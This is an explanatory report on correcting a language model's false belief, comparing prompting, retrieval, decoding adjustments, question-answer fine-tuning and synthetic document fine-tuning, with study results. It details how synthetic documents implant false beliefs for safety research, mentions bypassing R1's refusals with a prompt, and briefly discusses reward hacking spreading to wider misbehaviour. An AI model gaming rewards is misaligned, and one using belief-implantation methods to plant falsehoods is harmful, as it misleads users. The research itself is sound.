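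More forceful instructions are less reliable. When Sun and colleagues changed "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use", Mistral-7B's average score across the tasks rose from 46% to 49%, but OLMo2-7B's fell from 45% to 31%.

The same conflict can distort an automated test of the fix. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to grade answers against a reference and told it not to check the facts. It marked some answers wrong because they contradicted its knowledge, even though they matched the reference. If the model that grades the clinic's chatbot also believes that pitolisant is for adults only, it may mark the corrected answers wrong.

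### When the passage is wrong

Anything that makes a model rely more on passages also makes it more likely to accept false ones. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B answered 32% of a second set of single-step questions correctly without passages and 11% with false ones. Of the questions it could answer alone, it still answered 28.5% correctly when given false passages, according to *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*. Irrelevant passages did less damage, lowering its score on a Chinese pharmacists' examination from 64% to 62%.

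The formula for *P*(right) assumes that a failed search returns nothing, but most systems insert the best passages they find, even poor ones. Suppose the search finds the right passage for 70% of questions. Using Qwen's average scores, the model should be right about 62% of the time if the other searches return nothing, but only about 55% if they return false passages. An outdated document can't do much further harm where the model already has the old belief. But it can cause errors on facts the model had right, so there is good reason to run the neighbour questions with retrieval on.

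### Training a model to weigh its sources

Recent methods try to teach a model when to follow a passage and when to rely on its parametric knowledge. Knowledgeable-R1, the method in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, uses reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded answers more probable. For each question, the model writes several answers with the retrieved passages and several without them. Each answer receives a reward *R* based on whether it is correct. The training program then puts both groups together and computes

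advantage = (*R* − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose the passages are false, and four answers based on them are wrong and score 0, while four answers from parametric knowledge are right and score 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The program then makes the right answers more probable for the prompt that contains the false passages. When the passages are true, the answers based on them usually score higher. To stop the model from always following passages, the method also divides the penalty for lower-scoring answers from parametric knowledge by up to 100.

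After this training, Qwen's score with false passages rose from 11% to 29% on single-step questions, and from 13% to 44% on multi-step questions with one false step in the evidence. Its score with true passages also rose, from 74% to 81% on the single-step questions.

The cases that matter for correcting a wrong belief are those where the passage is right and the model is wrong. On single-step questions of this kind, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 73%, and ordinary reinforcement learning that always included the passages scored 72%. On a harder set with several reasoning steps, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 69% and the ordinary training scored 72%. A model that learns to resist false passages may therefore also resist some true corrections, because it has no sure way of telling which of its firmly held facts are out of date.

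Huang and colleagues' method, TRACE, draws its training data from debates between models. The model being trained proposes answers, a stronger model criticizes them, and a third decides when to stop. The record contains right answers, plausible wrong ones and points at which the model changed its answer. TRACE then fine-tunes the model through LoRA, using the ordinary loss for right answers. For wrong answers it adds −log(1 − *p*) for each token, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. This penalty rises steeply as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

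With TRACE, Qwen scored 87% on the single-step questions with true passages and 37% with false ones. When the passages contradicted each other, its score rose from 59.5% to 90.6%. Part of the gain came from writing complete answers rather than from choosing the better source. Fine-tuned models sometimes stopped partway, such as at "First" instead of "First Lady of the United States", and TRACE penalizes this separately. Removing that penalty lowered the average score by about four points, more than removing the debates did. TRACE was also less successful when useful passages were mixed with irrelevant ones, as they often are in practice. On one such test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31% with TRACE and 37% with Knowledgeable-R1.

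### Comparing answers with and without the passage

Other methods leave the weights unchanged and adjust the model's output as it writes. They run the model twice, with and without the passage, and favour the tokens that the passage made more likely. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, combine the two scores for each possible next token as

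(1 + *α*) · score with passage − *α* · score without passage,

where *α* sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the model scores "18" at 3 and "6" at 0 without the passage, and at 2.5 and 2 with it. It would still answer 18, although the passage has made 6 much more likely. With *α* = 1, the combined scores are 2 × 2.5 − 3 = 2 for "18" and 2 × 2 − 0 = 4 for "6", so the answer changes to 6.

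Applying this adjustment to every question lowers accuracy where there is no conflict. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, an earlier method with a fixed *α* raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on one set of conflict questions from 47% to 56%, but lowered it on TriviaQA, a collection of general knowledge questions, from 88.6% to 55.8%. Their method adjusts the output only when it predicts a conflict. It bases this prediction on the model's attention weights, which indicate how much each part of the prompt influences the next token. This raised accuracy on the conflict questions to 65% and left it almost unchanged on TriviaQA, at 88%.

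Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *CoRect*, looked for where in the network the passage loses its influence. In 500 conflict cases, they converted the network's intermediate state after each layer into a ranking of possible next tokens. In 282 of them, the right answer ranked first at some layer but was not the model's final answer. In 128 of these, it stayed first until the final layer. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes in rank may have been a normal part of the computation, but the result suggests that the model often picks up the fact from the passage and then overrides it. Their method finds the layers that work against the answer the passage supports and cancels that effect.

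Ye and colleagues train a detector to estimate whether a retrieved passage fits the question, whether it is factually consistent, and whether the model could answer without it. They pass these estimates to the model through a soft prompt, a short series of trained vectors placed before the text. When they mixed distracting passages into 30% of the retrieved material, accuracy fell by 7 points with this method and by 18 with ordinary prompting.

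Most of these remedies are out of reach for an operator who rents a model over the internet:

| Remedy | What the operator needs |
|---|---|
| Explain or repeat the correct passage | Control of the prompt |
| Compare outputs with and without the passage | The model's token scores, from two runs |
| Predict conflicts before comparing outputs | Token scores and attention weights |
| Cancel the layers that override the passage | The model's internal states as it runs |
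| Add a conflict detector and soft prompt | A copy of the model that accepts trained vectors as input |
| Knowledgeable-R1 or TRACE | The weights, and the means to train them |

In practice, every remedy except the first requires a copy of the weights, even if the operator never changes them, because commercial services seldom provide complete token scores or internal states. The first, asking the model to compare the passages with its own knowledge, needs only a prompt, but the results are not encouraging. Huang and colleagues tested one such method, Astute RAG, on Qwen's single-step questions. It raised the score from 74% to 78% when the passages were true, but when they were false it scored 10%, compared with 11% for ordinary retrieval.

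### What stays in the weights

The old belief stays in the model's weights, so the chatbot can return to it whenever the correct text is missing. This can happen when a search fails, a software update drops the text, or another team uses the same model without it. Even when the text is there, the model may abandon the correction if a user argues for the old belief.

The operator can see what the model still gets wrong on its own by running the target questions with the notice and retrieval switched off. The score should be the same as before the fix, apart from random variation. If the search finds the right passage for 98% of questions about pitolisant and the model always follows it, about 20 of every 1,000 answers will still give 18 as the minimum age.

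## Fine-tuning on corrected questions and answers

An operator who wants the chatbot to give the right age without including it in the prompt has to change the model's weights. Most first try fine-tuning on questions and answers, because the data is easy to write. They write questions about the fact, pair each with the correct answer, train the model on them, and then ask it about the fact again.

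### What the training rewards

For pitolisant, one pair might consist of the question "What is the minimum age for pitolisant in US patients with narcolepsy?" and the answer "6 years". On a commercial service, the operator uploads a file of such pairs and chooses the number of epochs (complete passes through the file). Google's service also lets the operator choose the adapter size (the number of added weights to train). The service works best with at least 100 to 500 examples, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*.

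The loss for one pair is

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*aᵢ* | *q*, *a*₁ … *aᵢ*₋₁),

where *q* is the question and *aᵢ* is the *i*-th token of the answer. This is the penalty used in pretraining, except that the sum usually covers only the answer. Once training has raised the probability of "6" to 99%, the loss for that token is 0.01 and the gradient has almost vanished, so further passes change very little.

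Training on the question-answer pair lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model learns to use pitolisant's new minimum age everywhere or only to answer "6" to that one question. The pair doesn't reward the model for including pitolisant in a child's treatment plan or penalize it for writing "for adults only" in a letter. The model improves at these tasks only if the weight changes that produce the trained answer also happen to affect them.

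### How five commercial models performed in 2024

In November 2024, Wu and colleagues measured the gap between how well models recite a fact and how well they use it. They trained three OpenAI models and two Google models through the companies' fine-tuning services. Some facts were new to the models: news from September 2024, and the weights, ages and occupations of invented people. Others replaced something the models had already learned: the medical guideline changes, and invented new names for functions and other objects in Scikit-Learn, a widely used programming library.

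Each fact appeared in the training file in one wording. Wu and colleagues ran the models through the file up to 30 times for new facts and 20 times for updates. They then reworded the questions about news and people, turned each guideline into a short patient case, and asked for a line of code that used the renamed object. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Question | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
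|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, as trained | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 6 |
| News, reworded | 98 | 66 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented people, as trained | 100 | 99 | 91 | 4 | 5 |
| Invented people, reworded | 89 | 35 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Guideline, as trained | 96 | 60 | 72 | 16 | 26 |
| Guideline, patient case | 54 | 36 | 30 | 16 | 22 |
| New code name, as trained | 100 | 100 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| New code name, used in code | 18 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

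The OpenAI models memorized nearly all the new facts. On the changed questions, they averaged about 60% for new facts and 25% for updates. The averages for all five models were lower, at 37% and 19%, because the two Gemini models learned almost nothing. Wu and colleagues suspect that Google's fine-tuning was too weak to overcome Gemini's earlier training, since the Gemini models mostly still replied that they knew of no such person.

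One of the guideline changes raised the age for routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, from 60 to 75 in adults without other conditions. After training, GPT-4o gave the new age when asked for it, but when asked about a healthy 72-year-old, it recommended the vaccine on the grounds that everyone aged 60 or over should have it. GPT-4o learned 72% of the guideline answers but got only 30% of the patient cases right, so it applied fewer than half of the guidelines it had learned. Some of that 30% may not be due to the training. Wu and colleagues give no scores for the patient cases before fine-tuning, and the Gemini models got 16% and 22% right despite learning little.

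Knowledge of code was even harder to update. GPT-4o learned that the function chi2 had been renamed chi_squared, but then wrote a program that called chi2_stat, which is neither name. Wu and colleagues suggest that guidelines are easier to update because the new recommendation is often already among the model's possible answers, whereas an invented function name is completely new to it. The renaming test is also unusually hard because every real program in the training text that calls the function uses the old name.

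The models did no better at drawing simple conclusions. GPT-4o learned that an invented person called Zihipel weighs 189 pounds, then answered "No" when asked whether Zihipel weighs more than 150. GPT-4o mini improved most on such yes-or-no questions, from 38% to 45%, which is still below the 50% expected from random guessing. When a question required comparing two people, only GPT-4o improved, from 34% to 39%.

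The models also gave some learned answers to questions those answers didn't fit. They learned that the temperature at the first pitch in Dodger Stadium on September 8, 2024 was 103°F. When Wu and colleagues changed the year in the question to 2030, even GPT-4o mini answered 103 instead of declining to predict. No model got more than 10% of these altered-date questions right. Fine-tuning may not be the only cause, since the Gemini models, which had learned almost none of the news, scored 2%.

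The scores may be slightly too high, because Wu and colleagues report each model's best result across the different numbers of epochs. An operator has to choose one version, and should use a separate set of questions to choose it so that the final test remains fair. It also helps to keep training after the model gets the trained answers right. The OpenAI models had memorized most of the pairs after about 10 epochs, but their scores on changed questions kept rising up to 30 epochs.

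### Fine-tuning compared with retrieval

An earlier comparison, *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2024), found that retrieval consistently beat fine-tuning, both for facts the models had encountered in pretraining and for entirely new ones. The models, which included Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, are now several generations old. They were also fine-tuned on plain text rather than questions and answers, so the result is closer to a test of continued pretraining than of the method described here.

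The figures for Qwen2.5-7B in the previous section suggest the same. With the right passage in its prompt, Qwen answered about 65% of the questions it couldn't answer without it, compared with the OpenAI models' average of 40% on patient cases after fine-tuning. This is only a rough comparison because the models and questions differ, and Qwen's figure applies only when the search finds the right passage.

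Wu and colleagues nonetheless see a need for fine-tuning that works. Retrieval adds text to every prompt, which becomes expensive over many questions, and the model may still override the retrieved text. These arguments matter most to an operator who has hundreds of corrections or whose model overrides the text. A clinic with one correction saves very little by removing a two-sentence notice from its prompts.

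### Many wordings, in both directions

Ovadia and colleagues also concluded that training on many variations of the same fact could help models learn it. This may be because a model trained on a single wording can lower its loss by linking "6" to that exact sentence. With fifty wordings, a weight change that suits only one sentence helps with one pair in fifty, while a change that links pitolisant to the new age helps with all of them and so accumulates faster.

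Wu and colleagues used one wording per fact, so their results don't show what a varied training file could achieve. They tried other formats on the news facts, but each still gave the model only one version of the fact, and none did better. With fill-in-the-gap sentences, the OpenAI models averaged 40% on the original questions and 25% on the reworded ones.

The variations should differ in more than their wording. For pitolisant, the operator could include patient cases, yes-or-no questions, requests to correct a draft letter, and conversations in which a doctor insists that the drug is for adults only. Some pairs should mark the limits of the correction. One could state that the approval doesn't cover a 5-year-old, and another could give the unchanged minimum age for a different narcolepsy drug. Without such pairs, the model could lower its loss by answering "6" to every question about age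 and narcolepsy. The operator has to keep the test questions and close paraphrases of them out of the training file.

The operator also needs pairs in which the question gives the age and the answer names the drug. If every question names pitolisant and every answer gives the age, training raises the probability of "6" after "pitolisant" but doesn't teach the model to produce the word "pitolisant". The model may then leave the drug out when a doctor asks, "Which drugs can I prescribe for a 7-year-old with narcolepsy?" This is an example of the reversal curse, in which a model trained only on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A.

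The problem also affects facts learned during pretraining, as Calderon and colleagues showed with reversed questions. It largely disappears when the sentence is in the prompt, because the model can then read both halves and work in either direction. In a training file, the remedy is to write each fact in both directions.

Even a large file can't cover every task in which the new age might matter. The next section describes one alternative, which is to train on documents that take the correct fact for granted.

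### Choosing the answers to train on

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on its own answers can work better than fine-tuning it on more accurate ones, if a truthfulness probe first removes the claims that the model does not treat as true.

The experiment used three models with about 7 billion weights each and covered biographies, plots and medical terms. One version of the training data came from Wikipedia. For the other, each model wrote its own descriptions, and a program split them into individual claims. One filter kept only the claims that Wikipedia supported, and the other kept only those that the probe classed as true. After fine-tuning with LoRA, the models described people, works and terms that were not in the training data. The table shows the percentage of correct claims in their descriptions of medical terms.

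| Training text | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 34.6 | 43.6 | 33.2 |
| Wikipedia | 56.8 | 44.1 | 48.9 |
| Model's own text, checked against Wikipedia | 60.9 | 54.6 | 57.9 |
| Model's own text, filtered by the probe | 68.8 | 60.7 | 65.1 |

The filter matters as much as the source. Mistral scored 41.1% when claims were dropped from its own text at random, well below the result with Wikipedia.

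The fine-tuned models improve on the originals partly because they write less. Before fine-tuning, Mistral made about 63 claims in each biography and almost never declined to write one. After fine-tuning on its own probe-filtered text, it made about 10 and declined 29% of the time. But fine-tuning on Wikipedia shortened its biographies by a similar amount and led it to decline almost as often, so brevity doesn't explain the difference in results between the two kinds of training text.

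A likelier explanation is that the training teaches a habit as well as a set of facts. Training a model on its own well-supported claims teaches it to state what it has already learned, while training it on unfamiliar facts teaches it to state things it has no basis for. The model may then make up more answers on other subjects, as a later section discusses.

This method is poorly suited to correcting a wrong belief. If a model treats 18 as the minimum age, the probe will probably class "approved from age 6" as false, and the filter will throw out the correction. The operator should therefore write the correction from a reliable source such as the drug's label. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* tested general accuracy on new subjects and did not try to correct particular errors. Its finding is more useful for the rest of the training file, where the model's own checked answers to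 neighbour and unrelated questions may be safer than text from other sources.

### A large real case: R1 1776

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with weights that anyone could download. R1 refused to answer many questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, and answered others with the government's position. In February the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version it had fine-tuned to remove this behaviour.

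Perplexity's experts identified about 300 censored topics and built a multilingual classifier to recognize them, which picked out 40,000 user prompts. The company then fine-tuned R1 on curated question-answer pairs, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity said finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of the hardest parts of the work, but didn't disclose their source. Outsiders therefore can't check how many of the answers were right.

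Perplexity tested the resulting model on more than 1,000 examples covering sensitive topics in several languages. Human reviewers and AI judges estimated how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitized answer. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the weights, describes the model as "unbiased, accurate, and factual" and says its reasoning scores equal the original's. However, the test on sensitive topics measured evasion, and a model can answer a question fully and still get the facts wrong.

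*R1dacted* (2025), an outside study, compared the accuracy of R1 1776 and the original R1 on 600 of 10,030 prompts that had triggered censorship in the original. Two AI judges compared the models' answers, with the original's apparently obtained using a prompt that got past its refusals. OpenAI's o3 judged the original more factual in 62.5% of cases, and GPT-4.1 did so in 58.2%. With 600 comparisons, chance alone would rarely move the result more than four points from 50%. These preferences don't measure how often either model was right, though, and AI judges make factual errors too. In one comparison, R1 1776 credited the dissident Qin Yongmin with co-writing Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 preferred the original's answer, which said only that he had signed it.

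The comparison also suggests that many of R1's refusals did not come from wrong beliefs. A model that declines to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests asserts nothing false about them, and R1 could often supply the facts once it answered. According to *R1dacted*, it also summarized and translated articles on censored subjects without any sign of censorship, so the refusals seem to have depended on a direct question. Training such a model to answer is closer to getting it to volunteer a fact it already knows than to replacing a minimum age of 18 with 6.

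The evidence is less favourable for R1's statements of the government's position, which are a better test of changed beliefs. In March 2025 the China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, tried Perplexity's free version of R1 1776 and found more nuance in English but little change in Chinese. When asked in Chinese about Taiwan, the model still called it "an inalienable part of China since ancient times", and it described reports of human rights abuses in Xinjiang as false accusations.

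Part of that result may be due to how Perplexity was running the model. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compared two copies of a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. One was the original 16-bit model, and the other was a quantized copy, which stores each weight in 8 bits to save memory. The quantized copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, and the 16-bit model refused none. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the 16-bit version but was serving the quantized one to customers. Perplexity fixed this by April 8, 2025, after the China Media Project's test.

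Rounding the weights brought back the old behaviour. It may have erased some of the small changes that fine-tuning had made, though Rager and colleagues did not establish the cause. An operator should therefore run the test questions on the exact version that users will receive.

The gap between languages is also hard to interpret, because it appears in models without DeepSeek's training. Fortune (2026) reports a study that tested several models on the same political questions in Chinese and English. Claude Sonnet's Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English answer 68.8% of the time. R1 1776's Chinese answers may therefore partly reflect its Chinese pretraining text, as well as deliberate censorship.

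The same study shows that further training can change a model's claims as well as its willingness to answer. A model that had called China an autocracy described it as democratic after the researchers trained the model on 64,000 examples of state-scripted text. To show a comparable change in R1 1776, a test would have to start with false claims that the original model asserted consistently, then repeat the questions in both languages after fine-tuning and add implication questions.

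### Which models customers could fine-tune in late 2026

Perplexity could train R1 as it liked because DeepSeek had published the weights. Customers of closed models depend on the developer to offer fine-tuning, and by late 2026 their options were shrinking.

| Provider | What customers could fine-tune |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed to new customers since May 2026; existing customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027 |
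| Google | Gemini models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Amazon Bedrock (July 2026) | Amazon's Nova models, Meta's Llama models up to 90 billion weights, and Claude 3 Haiku |

AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. Anthropic had already announced in February 2026 that it would retire the model from its own service (*Model deprecations*).

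Companies have also differed over what fine-tuning is for. In *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic advertised it as a way for the model to "acquire specialized business knowledge". Google Cloud now recommends ordinary fine-tuning for strict output formats, classification, extracting names and other details from text, and matching a style or tone. Its list doesn't include correcting facts, and Wu and colleagues' results with the older Gemini models give little reason to add it.

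A correction trained into a rented model also lasts only as long as that model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates for all three of the OpenAI models that Wu and colleagues tested: October 23, 2026 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and January 14, 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Customers' fine-tuned versions will be shut down on the same dates. A clinic that had trained the pitolisant correction into GPT-4o mini would have to test the replacement model for the same error and, if the error was there, correct it by some other means.

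## Fine-tuning on documents that take the correct fact for granted

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on thousands of machine-written documents that take the chosen fact for granted, such as news articles, textbook pages and office memos. Fine-tuning on question-answer pairs, by contrast, trains the model only on the answers in those pairs. Anthropic researchers published the SDF procedure in April 2025, mainly as a way to give models false beliefs for safety research. Slocum and colleagues later refined it and measured how deeply models held these beliefs.

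SDF uses the pretraining loss, which covers every token of a document rather than only an answer. Suppose a hospital memo reads, "The patient is seven, so we started her on pitolisant at 4.45 mg." The memo never mentions a minimum age, but a model that links pitolisant only with adults gives the drug's name a low probability after "seven", so the loss is high. As with varied questions, a change to the model lowers the loss across the whole file if it connects the new age with what else the model has learned about the drug.

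### Writing the documents

The process starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, including the background, reasons and consequences. For a false fact, the operator also has to settle awkward questions, such as whether a year would have the same length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance. A true correction avoids most of this work because the real world is already consistent. For pitolisant, the operator can take the approval dates, conditions and doses from the label, and add that the drug is still not approved for children under 6.

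A language model then turns the description into documents. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), one model writes the description, six to ten key facts and a list of 18 document types. Another model combines those types with six styles, three lengths from 110 to 520 words, and four ways of treating the fact: stating it, assuming it, mentioning it in passing or explaining it in detail. That makes 1,296 possible combinations for each fact.

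Variety in the documents helps most when the model has to use the fact. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions were used to generate them, down to a single instruction to paraphrase the description. Variety made little difference when they asked about the fact directly, but it greatly improved the model's reasoning about related matters. Wu and colleagues, who trained on one wording per fact, had found a similar gap between reciting a guideline and applying it.

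Next, a model criticizes each draft and rewrites it. Slocum and colleagues found that it helped a great deal to make the documents agree with the description and support the fact more clearly, but making them look realistic made almost no difference. A second round of revision didn't improve the results beyond the gains from the first.

They also replaced the people and institutions in the documents with famous or fictional ones, or removed them, and the belief stayed about as strong. An operator making a correction can therefore leave out invented doctors and clinics, which the model might otherwise learn along with the drug's new age. Machine-written names also tend to repeat. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for unsafe behaviour, once found "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in its synthetic documents. Its instructions now list names and phrases to avoid, and it suggests reading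 about five documents closely before generating the rest.

Documents written to correct a belief need more care over accuracy than those in most SDF research, where one more false detail does little harm. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found more factual errors in machine-written training text than in real text, including wrong company locations and certification details. If several hundred documents give the same wrong dose, the model could come to believe it. The operator can reduce this risk by including the drug's label in every writing request and having a program check each age and dose in the finished documents against the label.

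### Mixing and training

Training on the synthetic documents alone makes a model bring up the fact where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues describe a model trained on a false account of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, the model mentioned Relyvrio.

Two precautions were meant to keep the model from bringing up the implanted subject where it wasn't relevant. The training file included as many ordinary web pages as synthetic documents, and every synthetic document began with the same short tag, which was left out of the loss. The model can then learn that the subject comes up after the tag rather than everywhere. Because users never type the tag, the model raises the subject less often but still recalls the fact when a question calls for it. Even so, the trained models mentioned the subject somewhat more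 often than the original did.

The standard run uses LoRA and makes one pass through 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. The synthetic documents total about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 per fact to generate with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. Fewer may be enough, since the new belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. For plausible facts, repeating a small set of documents several times worked about as well as using new ones, but less plausible facts needed more variety. When Slocum and colleagues cut the set for one less plausible fact to 2,000 different documents but kept the total amount of training the same, the share of answers that agreed with the fact fell from 80% to 50%.

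Many commercial services accept only conversations as training data, not plain documents. Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic conversations worked as well as documents if the loss covered the user's messages as well as the assistant's replies. Training only on the assistant's replies, which is the usual practice, gave weaker results. The method still worked very well on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which the researchers could train only on conversations.

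Operators who have the weights face a different mismatch, because SDF trains a finished assistant on text that looks nothing like a conversation. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) examines an alternative called grafting. It trains the base model, the version from before assistant training, and adds the resulting change to the assistant:

*W*(new) = *W*(assistant) + [*W*(base, after) − *W*(base, before)].

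Grafting requires the weights of both versions, and developers don't always release the base model.

### Prompting, direct editing and SDF compared

Slocum and colleagues wrote 24 false facts for *Believe It or Not* and sorted them by how plausible a model would find them.

| Class | Example of a false fact | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025 | Nothing in the training text |
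| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | News reports, but no general knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science |

The researchers tried three ways of making Llama 3.3 70B believe each fact. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the best. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights to replace one association with another, and fed it the fact's description one sentence at a time. The third method was synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF).

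The tests of generality asked about the fact only indirectly. One model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply was consistent with the false fact or the true one.

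To test how robust the belief was, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked the model to find the errors in a text that supported the false fact, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the belief over four turns.

| Test | Prompting | Direct editing | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the fact in related tasks and estimates | Usually | Rarely | Usually |
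| Keeps to the fact when challenged | Often gives it up | Poorly | Usually |
| Ordinary truthfulness probe reads the fact as true | Usually | Poorly | Usually |
| Stricter probe can't tell it from genuine knowledge | No | No | Only for the most plausible facts |

Prompting worked well until someone disputed the model's answer, which supports the earlier warning that a user's arguments can override a correction in the prompt. Models trained with SDF often responded with counterarguments that cited details from their training documents. Direct editing tended to implant one consequence of a fact without the rest, and generating many more edits for each statement didn't consistently help.

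These results exclude replies that the judge found ambiguous. This matters most for events after the cutoff, where the trained model declined to answer about 20% of the time and the original model about 50%.

More reasoning did not undo the beliefs either. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, on six false facts and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Models trained only on English documents also expressed the beliefs when answering in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. By contrast, the China Media Project found that R1 1776 had changed little in Chinese.

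The evidence from inside the model is more mixed. A truthfulness probe trained on general knowledge usually classed the implanted fact as true and the fact it replaced as false. For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes specifically to tell the two apart. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all those dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated just before it.

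A model may believe a fact even if a probe can pick it out. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement looked. An operator can avoid giving the probe this cue by using documents that state a new guideline without calling it unexpected.

### Where SDF fails

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) worked poorly for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe an altered law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

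In a multiple-choice test before training, the probability that the model assigned to the false option explained about 60% of the variation in success between facts on most measures. The model's own rating of how plausible the fact sounded predicted success less well. An operator who has already used multiple choice to diagnose the error therefore has a rough idea of how hard the correction will be. If the model gives "6" a probability of 40%, SDF will probably need fewer documents than if it gives 0.1%.

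Adding the fact to the system prompt of a model already fine-tuned on it slightly strengthened belief in the subtle facts and in those dated before the model's knowledge cutoff, but weakened belief in the egregious ones.

A model can also learn a fact and still not act on it. Apollo Research had this problem repeatedly in 2026 while using SDF to test how models behave when they hold certain beliefs. It mostly trained OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, using about 9,600 documents, totaling 20.5 million tokens, per run. Slocum and colleagues used about as much text, but in more and shorter documents. The models Apollo trained could often state the facts when asked, yet their reasoning and actions in the tests stayed the same.

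Documents helped more when they were closer to the task. If a model is rewriting a particular kind of program, a general statement that European regulators prefer cautious programming might have less effect, or none, compared with a document about what the regulators require for that kind of rewrite. Apollo also placed the actual test prompts in front of the training documents. This increased recall more than anything else it tried, but some models then began to write like web pages instead of assistants, and Apollo largely gave up the technique.

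It also dropped the tag and, in some experiments, the web pages. Both changes make a model more likely to bring up the fact unprompted. Apollo wanted that, because its tests work only if the model takes the fact into account. A clinic would usually want the opposite, since a chatbot that brings up pitolisant in conversations about ordinary insomnia is annoying and may mislead people. The clinic would do better to keep the web pages and write documents that resemble the chatbot's real work, such as treatment plans, referral letters and requests to insurers.

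Apollo's results are less encouraging than those of Slocum and colleagues, whose models usually used the implanted facts in practical tasks. The difference may come from the models or from the tasks. Writing code for an oven requires a baking temperature, but a programmer can finish a job without thinking about regulators. Writing a treatment plan for a 7-year-old with narcolepsy is more like writing the oven code, because the plan depends on the relevant medical facts.

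*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on far more text, about 56,000 documents or 200 million tokens, which presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score without doing the work. A model that learns to do this can also start misbehaving more widely, and the documents did not prevent that. However, they taught the model a way to interpret its own conduct rather than a plain fact about the world, and Slocum and colleagues had already warned that their results might not extend to beliefs of that kind.

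### Varied text and true facts

Research on teaching models true facts also supports using varied documents. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model propose ways to study each document and then apply them in writing. For example, it might write a timeline of a historical period or connect a new fact about a person with older ones. Each strategy produces a separate training text.

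The tests used 3,449 obscure factual questions from SimpleQA, chosen because they had a source in Wikipedia, and questions about companies' financial filings from FinanceBench. Each set of machine-written text contained about four billion words, and 10% of the training data was ordinary pretraining text. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly.

| What the model received | SimpleQA subset | FinanceBench |
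|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, general strategies | 63.3 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, strategies aimed at the test | 66.3 | 25.2 |
| No training, relevant documents in the prompt | 65.9 | 44.4 |

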